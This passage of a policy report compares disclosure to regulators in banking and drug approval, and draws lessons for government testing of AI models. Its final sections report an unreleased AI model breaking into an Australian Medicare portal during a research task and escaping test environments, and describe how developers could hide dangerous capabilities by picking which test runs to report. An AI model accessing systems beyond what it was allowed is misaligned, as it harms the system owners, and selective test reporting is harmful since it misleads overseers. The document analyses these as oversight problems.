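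The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. In the first four months of the year, the unit exceeded the bank's risk limits more than 330 times. In January, the bank adopted a new model that halved the portfolio's measured risk. Traders also valued their positions too favorably, which hid more than $660 million of losses.

The subcommittee found that the bank had kept much of this from the OCC. The bank did not tell the regulator how fast the portfolio was growing, left data about the portfolio out of routine reports, and answered questions with general assurances and figures too broad to be useful. After newspapers wrote in April about the trades, the bank's chief financial officer told investors that regulators could see the positions fully, which the subcommittee found to be untrue.

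Nobody can conceal a loss of $6 billion for good, but the traders hoped that the market would turn. People who expect a problem to disappear think discovery is unlikely, even when it is almost certain, so the disclosure model from earlier in the report can still explain the traders' behavior. Engineers who expect to fix a dangerous flaw before the next release could likewise underestimate the chance that a government tester will find it, without ever deciding to deceive anyone.

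The OCC also missed clues it already had. Some of the bank's reports recorded the broken limits, but the OCC did not follow up. It did not notice when other reports stopped arriving, so it could not treat their absence as bad news.

In September 2013, British and American authorities fined JPMorgan about $920 million. The British share was £137.6 million, partly for breaching Principle 11. JPMorgan had withheld information despite compulsory access in one country and a general duty of openness in the other. Either rule may still have produced many successful disclosures that outsiders never heard about. But the case shows that regulators still need a company to be candid even when they have examiners inside it.

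### Examiners who avoided conflict

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, why its examiners had not done more. He could question anyone. According to ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings From Inside New York Fed*, his 27-page report described managers who watered down findings through layers of review and examiners who were afraid to contradict them. Several people told him that supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks" and so were less forceful in finding and following up on problems.

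Bank examiners have a practical reason to be deferential. The law entitles them to a bank's documents, but they need its staff to explain the documents and tell them which ones matter. If examiners antagonize the staff, they may lose that help. Good relations keep information flowing, but they also make examiners reluctant to use what they learn.

Some of this behavior continued. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations before it fired her. According to Fortune's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), the recordings showed that the New York Fed was at times reluctant to push hard against Goldman, almost three years after Beim submitted his report. One examiner's recordings can't represent the whole institution, but they matched what Beim had heard from many of her predecessors.

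The New York Fed's experience suggests that good relations, which supporters of voluntary AI testing usually count purely as a benefit, also have a drawback. The drawback is probably greater for a tester that has no legal powers, because a bank can't expel its examiners, whereas a developer can decline to renew an agreement with CAISI. An official who knows this may soften a finding to protect the next test, in which case the tester would learn more from developers but do less about what it learned.

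### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, mainly because of problems its examiners had already seen. It took deposits from technology companies, put much of the money into long-term bonds and lost heavily on them when interest rates rose. On March 8 it announced a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after.

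The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from the review it published that spring, found that examiners noted weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank failed first. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, examiners also found problems in November 2021 with the bank's plan for raising cash in an emergency, and the bank had fixed only some of them when it failed.

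Another part of the Federal Reserve review records that examiners had issued 54 findings since 2019 and that 31 were still open at the end of 2022, about three times the average for similar banks. Yet from 2017 through 2021, examiners rated the bank's management satisfactory and its liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) strong.

The bank was not entirely honest about its own risks. In April 2022, when it was exceeding its internal limit on interest-rate risk, it changed its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits in place. This lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. An AI developer could similarly adjust a safety test until its model passed. The Federal Reserve also says that its examiners missed some important problems. But they knew enough to act much sooner than they did, so greater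 resolve from supervisors would probably have helped more than greater candor from the bank.

People still dispute why supervisors were so slow. The 2023 review partly blamed looser rules for mid-sized banks and a policy of reducing the burden on them. Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, commissioned a new review from a consulting firm, Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* justified the new review by saying that Federal Reserve staff had done the first one quickly and with a limited scope.

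Bowman presented the preliminary findings in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that they attribute the problem to a culture in which examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk a mistake, rather than to the looser rules. Lawmakers had already questioned Starling's independence in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), because Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the official who designed those rules.

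McMurray writes in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* that Starling's interim report draws on interviews with 16 employees of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. One employee had found weaknesses in every area that the 2021 liquidity review examined. There is disagreement about the looser rules, but both reviews found that the warning signs had reached the supervisors. Bowman said that they "knew, or should have known" about the bank's vulnerabilities as early as March 2022.

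Bowman has since cut the Federal Reserve's supervision division by about 30%, and examination teams must now send its leaders a monthly report listing every matter they were unsure whether to act on. In testimony published on November 30, 2026, she cited the Starling review as a basis for further restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*.

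The monthly reports should make it less likely that an examiner's doubts never get past a regional office. But examiners who fear blame for leaving something out may list every doubt they have, and a smaller staff will have to read the lists.

Two other regulators, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, took a different approach in October 2025, proposing to reserve formal warnings mostly for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. Under such a rule, a bank would risk less by admitting to a weak procedure, which could make it more candid about small problems. Examiners would also have less leverage over bad management that had not yet cost the bank money, as was the case at Silicon Valley Bank for several years.

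### Suspicious activity reports

American banks must also tell the government about their customers. If a bank suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves the proceeds of crime, it has to file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN. It can be fined for failing to file, but customers can't successfully sue it for filing, and it must not tell them about the report. A bank therefore risks little by filing a weak report and a great deal by leaving out one that turns out to matter. This leads to defensive reporting, which sponsors of drug trials also practice.

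The economist Előd Takáts modeled the problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007). In his model, a bank sees how suspicious each transaction looks, and the government uses the bank's reports to choose what to investigate. Higher fines lead the bank to report transactions that look less and less suspicious. Beyond some point, the extra reports make the useful ones so hard to find that the government learns less overall.

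A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose that a bank handles 10,000 unusual transactions. For 100 of them the chance of a crime is 50%, for 900 it is 5%, and for the other 9,000 it is 0.1%. Filing a report costs the bank 10. It files whenever the chance of a crime multiplied by the expected fine for missing one is at least 10. The police can investigate 100 reports and can't tell the strong ones from the weak.

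| Expected fine for a missed crime | Bank files if the chance of a crime is at least | Reports filed | Crimes among them | Crimes the police find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 95 | about 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 104 | about 1 |

With the highest fine, the bank reports every transaction, so its reports help the police no more than picking transactions at random would. Takáts suggested lower fines, or a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of 90 would raise the cost of filing a report to 100, and a bank facing a fine of 1,000 would go back to reporting only the 100 most suspicious transactions.

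Banks and similar institutions filed about 81,000 suspicious activity reports in 1997 and more than 730,000 in 2008. In the 2023 fiscal year, FinCEN received about 4.6 million from all the kinds of business that must now file. Some of this growth comes from new rules and new kinds of fraud, so the increase alone doesn't measure defensive reporting.

Banks and investigators give different impressions of how useful the reports are. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions and reported in 2018 that the median bank heard back from law enforcement on 4% of its reports. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that more than 72% of the investigators it surveyed at six agencies had used reports that banks file under these laws. Both findings can be true, because an investigator can read a report without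 contacting the bank, and a weak report may become valuable years later when the same name turns up in another case.

The example's main weakness is that real reports contain names and explanations that police can search. Excessive reporting does less damage when readers can sort the reports, and AI may make sorting much easier. A small government testing body would still struggle with near misses that developers deliberately described vaguely.

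Banks filed large numbers of reports, but some still chose not to monitor transactions that they might have had to report. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges over money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. For roughly six years it had left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18 trillion, outside its automatic monitoring, so it could miss suspicious transactions that it should have reported.

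Regulators have tried to reduce the least useful filings. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that they need not file a report merely because a customer's cash transactions are close to the $10,000 threshold for automatic reporting, or record their reasons each time they decide not to file. Both changes make it safer for banks not to report weak cases, as Takáts's model supports, but they leave the fines unchanged.

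AI developers would have somewhat different incentives because they would be reporting their own failures, while a bank that files these reports is reporting on somebody else. A developer might therefore file many reports about trivial events and still withhold the one that could delay a launch.

### Candor, secrecy and the public

American bank examiners have had legal powers since the 1860s, so nobody can compare today's banks with banks that regulators examined by agreement. The record can still rule out the strongest version of the claim that mandatory testing reduces candor. Examiners with the power to punish learned a great deal about Silicon Valley Bank, and much of their work with other banks consists of discussion that never leads to a formal order. Those discussions take place under the threat of fines and prosecution, which fits Ayres and Braithwaite's view that regulators can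 persuade because they can also punish. JPMorgan's conduct shows that the same powers don't guarantee candor when a bank has a serious problem and hopes to get out of it.

Secrecy probably helps, but some of the people it harmed had no say in it. About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, and the customers who held them could not learn that the bank had 31 open warnings. The Federal Reserve published more than two dozen confidential documents about the bank only after it had failed, according to regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Earlier publication might have pushed the bank to fix its problems, or it might have started the run sooner.

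The best reason for secrecy in banking is that bad news can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. That reason hardly applies to AI. News of a dangerous flaw in a model may embarrass the developer and show attackers what to try, but the risk from attackers mostly ends once the developer has fixed the flaw or withdrawn the model.

Secrecy also protects officials. Beim found that secrecy slowed the New York Fed down and gave power to people who used it to shield banks. When Bowman announced Starling's findings, the Federal Reserve did not release the full report, and Starling said it could not share the report without its client's permission. Outsiders therefore had to judge the findings largely from the account of the official who had ordered the work. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the preliminary findings as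 an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

A legislature could get most of the benefit of this secrecy without adopting all of it. It could let developers share documents with a government tester without losing legal privilege, and keep the reports out of private lawsuits, while requiring the tester to publish its findings after a fixed period. Developers would know from the start that their disclosures would eventually become public, and so would the officials deciding how to respond to them.

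## Drug regulation

Outsiders seldom learn what banks tell their examiners, but they know much more about what drug companies tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because the agency publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves. Researchers have compared these reviews with what medical journals published about the same trials, where no law required the companies to publish.

The FDA must also approve a new drug before any company can sell it in the United States. This power should discourage candor more than any other, because a single worrying result can keep a product off the market for years.

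### What companies must tell the FDA

A company that wants to test a drug on people first sends the FDA its animal results, a description of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first trial. The agency has 30 days to object, and it can halt a trial later if it thinks patients are in danger. Early trials give the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to see whether they tolerate it. Later ones look for the right dose and signs of benefit in a few hundred patients, and the final ones measure the benefit in hundreds or thousands.

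During the trials, the company must report any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused within 15 days, or within seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. When the company applies for approval, it must submit the results of all the trials, good and bad, with the raw data. FDA statisticians then check the company's analysis. The agency aims to decide within about a year.

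After approval, the company must keep reporting serious and unexpected side effects, and the FDA can require further studies. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* that hundreds of these studies are behind schedule. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes research that found companies had completed such studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that needed them. These findings can both be true, because a late study may still get finished. But companies have less reason to hurry when they are already selling the drug.

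### Where informal advice fits in

Companies can also ask the FDA for advice, but they don't have to. They usually ask before the first human trial, before the large final trials and before applying for approval. A company sends its questions and some background data, and FDA staff reply in writing or at a meeting. If the two sides agree on the design of the final trials, the FDA will normally accept that design later unless the science has changed.

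Companies request thousands of these meetings a year from an agency that can reject their products, so a regulator's power does not end informal contact. It may encourage it, since advice on trial design is more useful when it comes from the people who will judge the results. The power to approve drugs probably increases *b*, the benefit of talking to officials, contrary to the assumption in the disclosure model presented earlier that a mandate would reduce it.

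But a company can ask for advice without being candid. It chooses the questions, and much of what it sends is material it would have to file anyway. The FDA releases some of the meeting minutes when it approves a drug, but outsiders usually can't read the minutes for drugs that fail. There is little public evidence on how often companies use these meetings to volunteer bad news.

Some lawyers think publicity would make the exchanges less useful. In 2025 the FDA began publishing its letters explaining why it refused to approve a drug. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued at a conference in June 2026 that this violates the agency's own regulations, according to RAPS's *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law, hinder discussion with sponsors*. As the headline suggests, the policy may also make companies more guarded, but it is too early to tell. The FDA's reason for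 publishing was that companies had been misleading investors and patients. Its researchers found in 2015 that companies announcing a rejection left out about 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness.

### Two accounts of the same 74 trials

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, led the best-known comparison of the trial results companies filed with the agency and those journals published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) covers 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The agency's reviews of these drugs included 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers looked for a journal article on each trial and, when they found none, asked the company, eventually by certified letter.

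| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article made the result look favorable | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Unfavorable | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Journals published 37 of the 38 favorable trials. Of the 36 others, 22 were never published, 11 were published as successes, and only three were reported accurately. A doctor who read all 51 articles would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but only 51% of all 74 trials had.

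The 11 recast trials show how a company can publish a trial but hide its main result. Before a trial begins, its protocol (the written plan) names a primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the drug worked. In these trials, the drug did not do significantly better than a placebo on that measurement. The articles presented a better result as if it were the primary outcome, and nine of them left out the original primary outcome altogether.

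Researchers can easily make an ineffective drug look effective without inventing data. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes of a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

The selection also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues used a standard scale of effect size, on which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The effect was larger in the journals for each of the 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%. All 12 still beat placebo when the researchers pooled the trials.

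The FDA got all 36 disappointing results, while doctors got accurate accounts of only three. This is strong evidence against the view that compulsion mainly produces paperwork and voluntary disclosure is more truthful, because the companies, drugs and trials were the same in both cases.

The study by Turner and colleagues is weaker evidence about AI testers than it first appears. Journal articles are public and help to sell drugs, whereas a developer that confides in CAISI is speaking privately to people who don't buy its product. Companies might have been much more forthcoming with a friendly official than they were with doctors. Journals may also have rejected some of the disappointing papers, and Turner and colleagues could not tell how often that happened. Because they judged the articles against the FDA's files, they could not detect anything that companies had kept from the FDA.

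The public does not always learn what companies tell the regulator. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, another analysis of antidepressant trials, relied on files that the FDA released on request. The files lacked the average improvement in nine trials that had found no significant benefit. The researchers found the figures for four of these trials on the website of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline.

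### Better reporting after 2007

In 2007 Congress required companies and universities to register most trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post the results of many of them there. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 favorable trials again appeared accurately in journals. Seven of the 15 unfavorable trials (47%) also did, up from 11% for the older drugs on a slightly different count. Six of the other eight were never published in journals, and the company behind the remaining two combined them in one article that reported a favorable result.

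*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined 142 trials behind 37 drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions and found a larger change. Only 10% of the trials that predated the law had results on the public website, compared with 100% of those it covered. Before the law, favorable trials were about one and a half times as likely as the others to be published in a journal. Afterward, all the trials were published, whether or not they were favorable.

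The law may not be the only reason that reporting improved. Leading medical journals had announced in 2004 that they would refuse to publish trials that were not registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% within about five months. Antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity. Turner and colleagues think that the policy changes played a major role but accept that reporting might have improved a lot without them. The journals' rule shows that laws are not the only way to change companies' behavior, since editors did so quickly by withholding publication, which companies wanted.

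### Missing results that anyone can see

The trials that Zou and colleagues studied had all helped a drug win approval, so the FDA already had their results. Compliance is much worse among trials in general. The law requires the company or institution running a trial to post the results within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) found that in the law's first years, only 13.4% of the 13,327 trials that probably had to report did so within 12 months.

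Officials blamed some of this on confusion about which trials the law covered, and clearer rules took effect in 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked the 4,209 trials whose results were due under these rules by September 2019. Only 40.9% had reported results on time, and 63.8% had reported them at all. The share reported on time stopped rising in mid-2018 and was no higher in 2022.

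The FDA's newest figure, announced in April, shows that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the website (FDA, 2026). The share was about 36% in DeVito and colleagues' data, although the two groups chose their trials differently. On March 30, more than 18 years after the law was passed, the agency had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. Some of the recipients may have sent in results that had not yet passed a quality check.

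The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial. But DeVito and colleagues saw no sign that regulators had enforced this penalty, and by the time of Turner's 2022 study the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines. The FDA has more recently sent a few formal letters. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that Duchesnay and Addex received them in October 2026.

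In the disclosure model, a large penalty did little when discovery was unlikely. Here, anyone can discover the omission online, but the penalty does little because nobody expects to pay it. A reporting duty needs both a good chance of discovery and a penalty that people expect to pay.

Companies complied better than universities and government bodies. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. Companies likely did better because large ones have departments for dealing with regulators, as George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, suggested in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*. Lawyers like the telecoms executive's two may make a company guarded, but such staff also make sure it files what the law requires. Even so, once a company's trial was overdue, it was more likely than other overdue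 trials to stay unreported, which suggests that some of the remaining gaps were deliberate.

### Too many safety reports

During drug trials, companies send the FDA far more reports of adverse reactions than it can use, much as banks send regulators too many reports of suspicious transactions.

The agency tried to stop this with a rule in 2010. According to CTTI's *Safety Reporting Meeting Summary* (2021), the rule made clear that companies should not send urgent reports of individual cases when there was little reason to think the drug was responsible. Five years later, FDA staff took a random sample of 160 urgent reports that had reached its cancer drug office. Jarow, Casak and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, judged only 22 informative, or about one in seven. The office had been receiving more than 17,000 reports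 a year, so at that rate its staff had to find roughly 2,400 informative ones among 15,000 others.

Jonathan Jarow, who led the audit, complained that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*. Their behavior is understandable because, like banks, they risk more by leaving out a report than by sending a pointless one. The 2010 rule redefined what companies should report but left that imbalance in place.

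Many single cases are also uninformative. If one elderly patient in a trial has a heart attack, nobody can say whether the drug caused it. If 12 patients on the drug have heart attacks and only three on the placebo do, there is reason to suspect the drug. The rule therefore also requires companies to report when events of a given kind are more common among patients taking the drug. AI developers face much the same problem. Officials learn little when a model behaves oddly once in a test, but they could learn a lot from how many times it does so in 1,000 attempts.

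The FDA has responded mostly with guidance and software. RAPS's *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative* notes that the agency had already issued two guidance documents when the audit appeared. In Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*, an agency official asked companies to apply consistent standards when they judge what caused a reaction. She also described plans to receive the reports as digital data, and the FDA made this format compulsory for many reports from April 2026. Its staff can now sort reports more easily and spot patterns across them, but companies still have the same reasons to send too many.

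The duty may still do more good than harm. The one in seven reports that were informative include warnings that may protect patients still taking the drug, and the FDA gets them within days. The audit could not show how many of these warnings companies would have sent voluntarily, or how many informative cases they failed to report.

### Companies that kept quiet

Some companies have withheld serious information despite a clear duty to report it. In July 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to plead guilty to three federal charges, one of them for leaving certain safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia out of its reports to the FDA between 2001 and 2007. The missing data included two studies the company had carried out because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. The fine on this charge was about $243 million, part of a $3 billion settlement that mostly concerned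 other conduct.

Outsiders had begun to warn about Avandia by then, helped by an earlier disclosure requirement. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit in which New York's attorney general accused it of hiding unfavorable trials of the antidepressant Paxil, and agreed to put its trial results online. Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski used those results in 2007 to argue that Avandia increased the risk of heart attacks. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a reanalysis of a large trial did not confirm the increased risk. The company's omissions were still serious, because for six years it had made that judgment in the FDA's place.

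AveXis, a subsidiary of Novartis, withheld a data problem from the FDA for only a few months, but the agency approved its treatment during that time. The company makes Zolgensma, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in young children. On March 14, 2019, it learned that someone had manipulated data from animal tests in its application. The FDA approved the treatment on May 24 without knowing this. AveXis told the agency on June 28, 106 days after learning of the problem and five weeks after the approval.

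Novartis said it had wanted to finish its own investigation first. The FDA thought the results in children still justified keeping the treatment on the market. It warned that it might seek civil or criminal penalties, then closed the matter in 2020 without any. Novartis promised to tell the agency about future credible allegations of this kind within five business days.

The AveXis case is the best example in drug regulation of what opponents of mandatory testing fear from a power to block releases. AveXis had a strong reason to say nothing until the FDA had decided, and it said nothing until then. It is less certain that this was its motive, because companies often investigate before they report. An AI developer with a strange test result would want to do the same. A law could address this by counting the reporting deadline from the first credible suspicion rather than from the end of the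 investigation, though this would cause some false alarms.

Companies can be quick to disclose information when it helps them. After the FDA's advisers voted to delay approval of the cancer drug Xpovio, its maker, Karyopharm, submitted some data from another trial. The agency then approved the drug for a narrower group of patients, according to Pink Sheet.

### Registering tests in advance

The FDA knew about the 36 disappointing antidepressant trials because companies must send it a protocol before a trial begins, not because the companies were candid. The protocol includes the outcomes the company will measure and how it will analyze them. Officials can ask for results that don't arrive, and they can compare the report with the protocol to see whether the company switched to a more flattering outcome. Since the 2007 law, outsiders can do some of this too. *Registration and reporting of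 clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains that researchers must register a trial publicly within 21 days of enrolling the first patient.

Most AI testing has nothing like this. Developers generally choose their own tests, run them on many versions of a model and decide afterward which results to write up. A government tester who receives ten results can't tell whether the developer ran ten tests or 50. In disclosure theory, this kind of doubt lets companies with bad news hide among those that have nothing to report.

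A developer could conceal a dangerous capability without lying by choosing which test results to report. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. A test of ten attempts has a 35% chance of showing no successes. If the developer runs that test five times and reports only the run with the fewest successes, the chance that the report shows none rises to 88%. A tester who had the test plan beforehand would know to expect results from 50 attempts.

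A developer could file such a plan with CAISI or AISI before testing a model. It would list the tests, the model version, the number of attempts, the tools the model could use and the score that would count as alarming. This would require much less trust than asking the developer to volunteer bad results, and the tester would not need any power over the release. It would also make it harder for a developer to avoid a subject, because the tester would ask why a plan had no test for biological weapons.

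Two differences between drugs and AI models would limit what registering tests achieves. A drug stays the same molecule from the first trial to the pharmacy, but a developer may keep training a model after testing it, so the rules would have to say which changes require a new test. Registration adds little work to a large drug trial that takes years, but an AI engineer can think of a test and run it the same afternoon. Registration would therefore suit the main tests before a release better than everyday experiments.

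The last difference is that drug companies can't choose to stay ignorant of whether their drugs work, because the FDA won't approve a drug for sale without trials. An AI developer that doesn't need permission to release a model can plan fewer tests. A tester could still notice the missing tests, but the record of ClinicalTrials.gov suggests that many organizations will leave a visible gap unfilled if they face no consequences.

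Registration also can't cover events nobody planned to look for, such as an AI agent escaping from its test environment. Drug companies report unplanned events in the urgent safety reports, six in seven of which gave the FDA's reviewers little or no information. A government AI tester would still depend on someone at the company deciding that such an event was worth reporting.

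## What AI developers have told governments voluntarily

Developers have mostly had no legal duty to report events, so they have had to decide which ones to report. Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of a test and hacked someone. How companies acted without a clear requirement is the most direct evidence about *v*, the share of serious findings that developers volunteer.

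### Access since 2024

Governments' access to models has improved greatly. In November 2023, leading developers agreed at a summit in Britain that governments should be able to test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that AISI had been unable to do this with most of the leading models. By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five developers, and the British AI minister was calling AISI's access unparalleled.

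Neither country passed a testing mandate in that time, so companies don't need one to give testers access to their models. The possibility of a law may still have encouraged them. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, and a developer that wanted to avoid such rules had a reason to cooperate.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. One commitment was to share information about dangerous abilities and safety problems with governments and other companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024.

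Researchers turned the companies' commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the companies had published. Two of them independently scored each company on each question and agreed in about three-quarters of the 480 cases. The whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

Four of the questions concerned sharing information:

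| Question | Companies with a yes |
|---|---|
| Does it belong to a forum for sharing information? | 16 |
| Does it share information with other companies? | 9 |
| Does its forum share information about risks? | 7 |
| Does it share non-public information with the government? | 2 |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in the last row, got the point because they had signed memoranda that let the US AI Safety Institute use their models directly. The question therefore measured access more than candor, since a company could get the point without volunteering any information to officials.

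The other 14 companies may have done better than their scores of zero reflect. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company that privately phoned an official about a dangerous result would have received no credit. The White House had no system for checking whether companies kept their promises, so nobody was in a position to record such calls.

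All 16 companies published what their models could do, which the researchers attribute to market forces. AI developers will publish favorable results without a law requiring it, as drug companies did with their favorable trials.

### Flaws that testers found

The best-documented successes of voluntary testing are cases in which testers found flaws and developers fixed them. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had discovered in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them might have taken control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic reported the same month that it had redesigned part of its safeguards because of a weakness that government testers had found.

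The testers could do this because the companies gave them more than an ordinary customer gets, including unpublished details of how the safeguards worked. Sharing those details was a form of openness, but in these cases the testers found the flaws and the companies did not disclose them. The arrangement also gives a developer free expert help, which it would still want if the law required testing. Drug companies keep asking the FDA for advice even though the agency can reject their products.

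Anthropic came closer to being candid about its Mythos model. It briefed US officials on the model's hacking abilities before announcing it in April 2026, and then gave access only to selected organizations. The briefing carried some risk for the company, because officials who hear that a model is dangerous may restrict it. But Anthropic was about to say much the same thing publicly, and some customers want to buy a model that is very good at finding security flaws.

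### Weaknesses in cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic provided a better example later in 2026. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about "what to disclose and when."

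Three days earlier, the NSA had cited private disclosures from AI companies when it urged everyone to replace vulnerable encryption sooner, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) recounts that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement it issued with two other federal bodies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. Despite these mixed messages, the government had the information and could act on it before the public knew.

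These disclosures match what defenders of voluntary testing say happens. No journalist or victim is known to have forced Anthropic and OpenAI to speak, and a testing law could not easily have listed such a discovery in advance. Outsiders cannot judge how promptly the companies spoke, because both are withholding the exact dates along with their methods.

The finding also did the companies less harm than admitting a fault of their own would have, because the weaknesses are in widely used mathematics that other people devised. The two companies use it too, and now plan to finish replacing it in their own systems by the middle of 2027, so they had as much reason as anyone to want the government's help. In the disclosure model, *b* was large and *L* was fairly small, although revealing such an ability does give officials a reason to restrict a developer's research.

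The setting was also not entirely informal. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, responded by reminding the companies of their promises in the White House accord. His task force had warned them in October that it would not tolerate late notification. The companies might have reported the weaknesses just as quickly without that warning, but the episode can't show how they would behave toward officials who couldn't pressure them.

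### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was much slower to report an embarrassing incident. In June 2026, one of its unreleased models was researching how much Australia spends on medicines when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to Parliament.

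| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The model enters the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff open the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw and tell the country's cyber intelligence agency |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
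| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI therefore told the agency 29 days after recording the breach and almost 12 weeks after the breach itself. It wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Altman may not have known about it, in which case the failure resembled the one at Goldman Sachs, where the people who dealt with the British regulator had not heard what their colleagues knew.

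OpenAI said it had delayed because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, the same reason Novartis had given in the Zolgensma case. The extra month did not make the account reliable. The email reported no evidence that the model had obtained credentials, but a statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things it had retrieved. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes that statement at length. The statement also described activity on three other Australian government websites, though in at least one case the model seems to have taken only public data.

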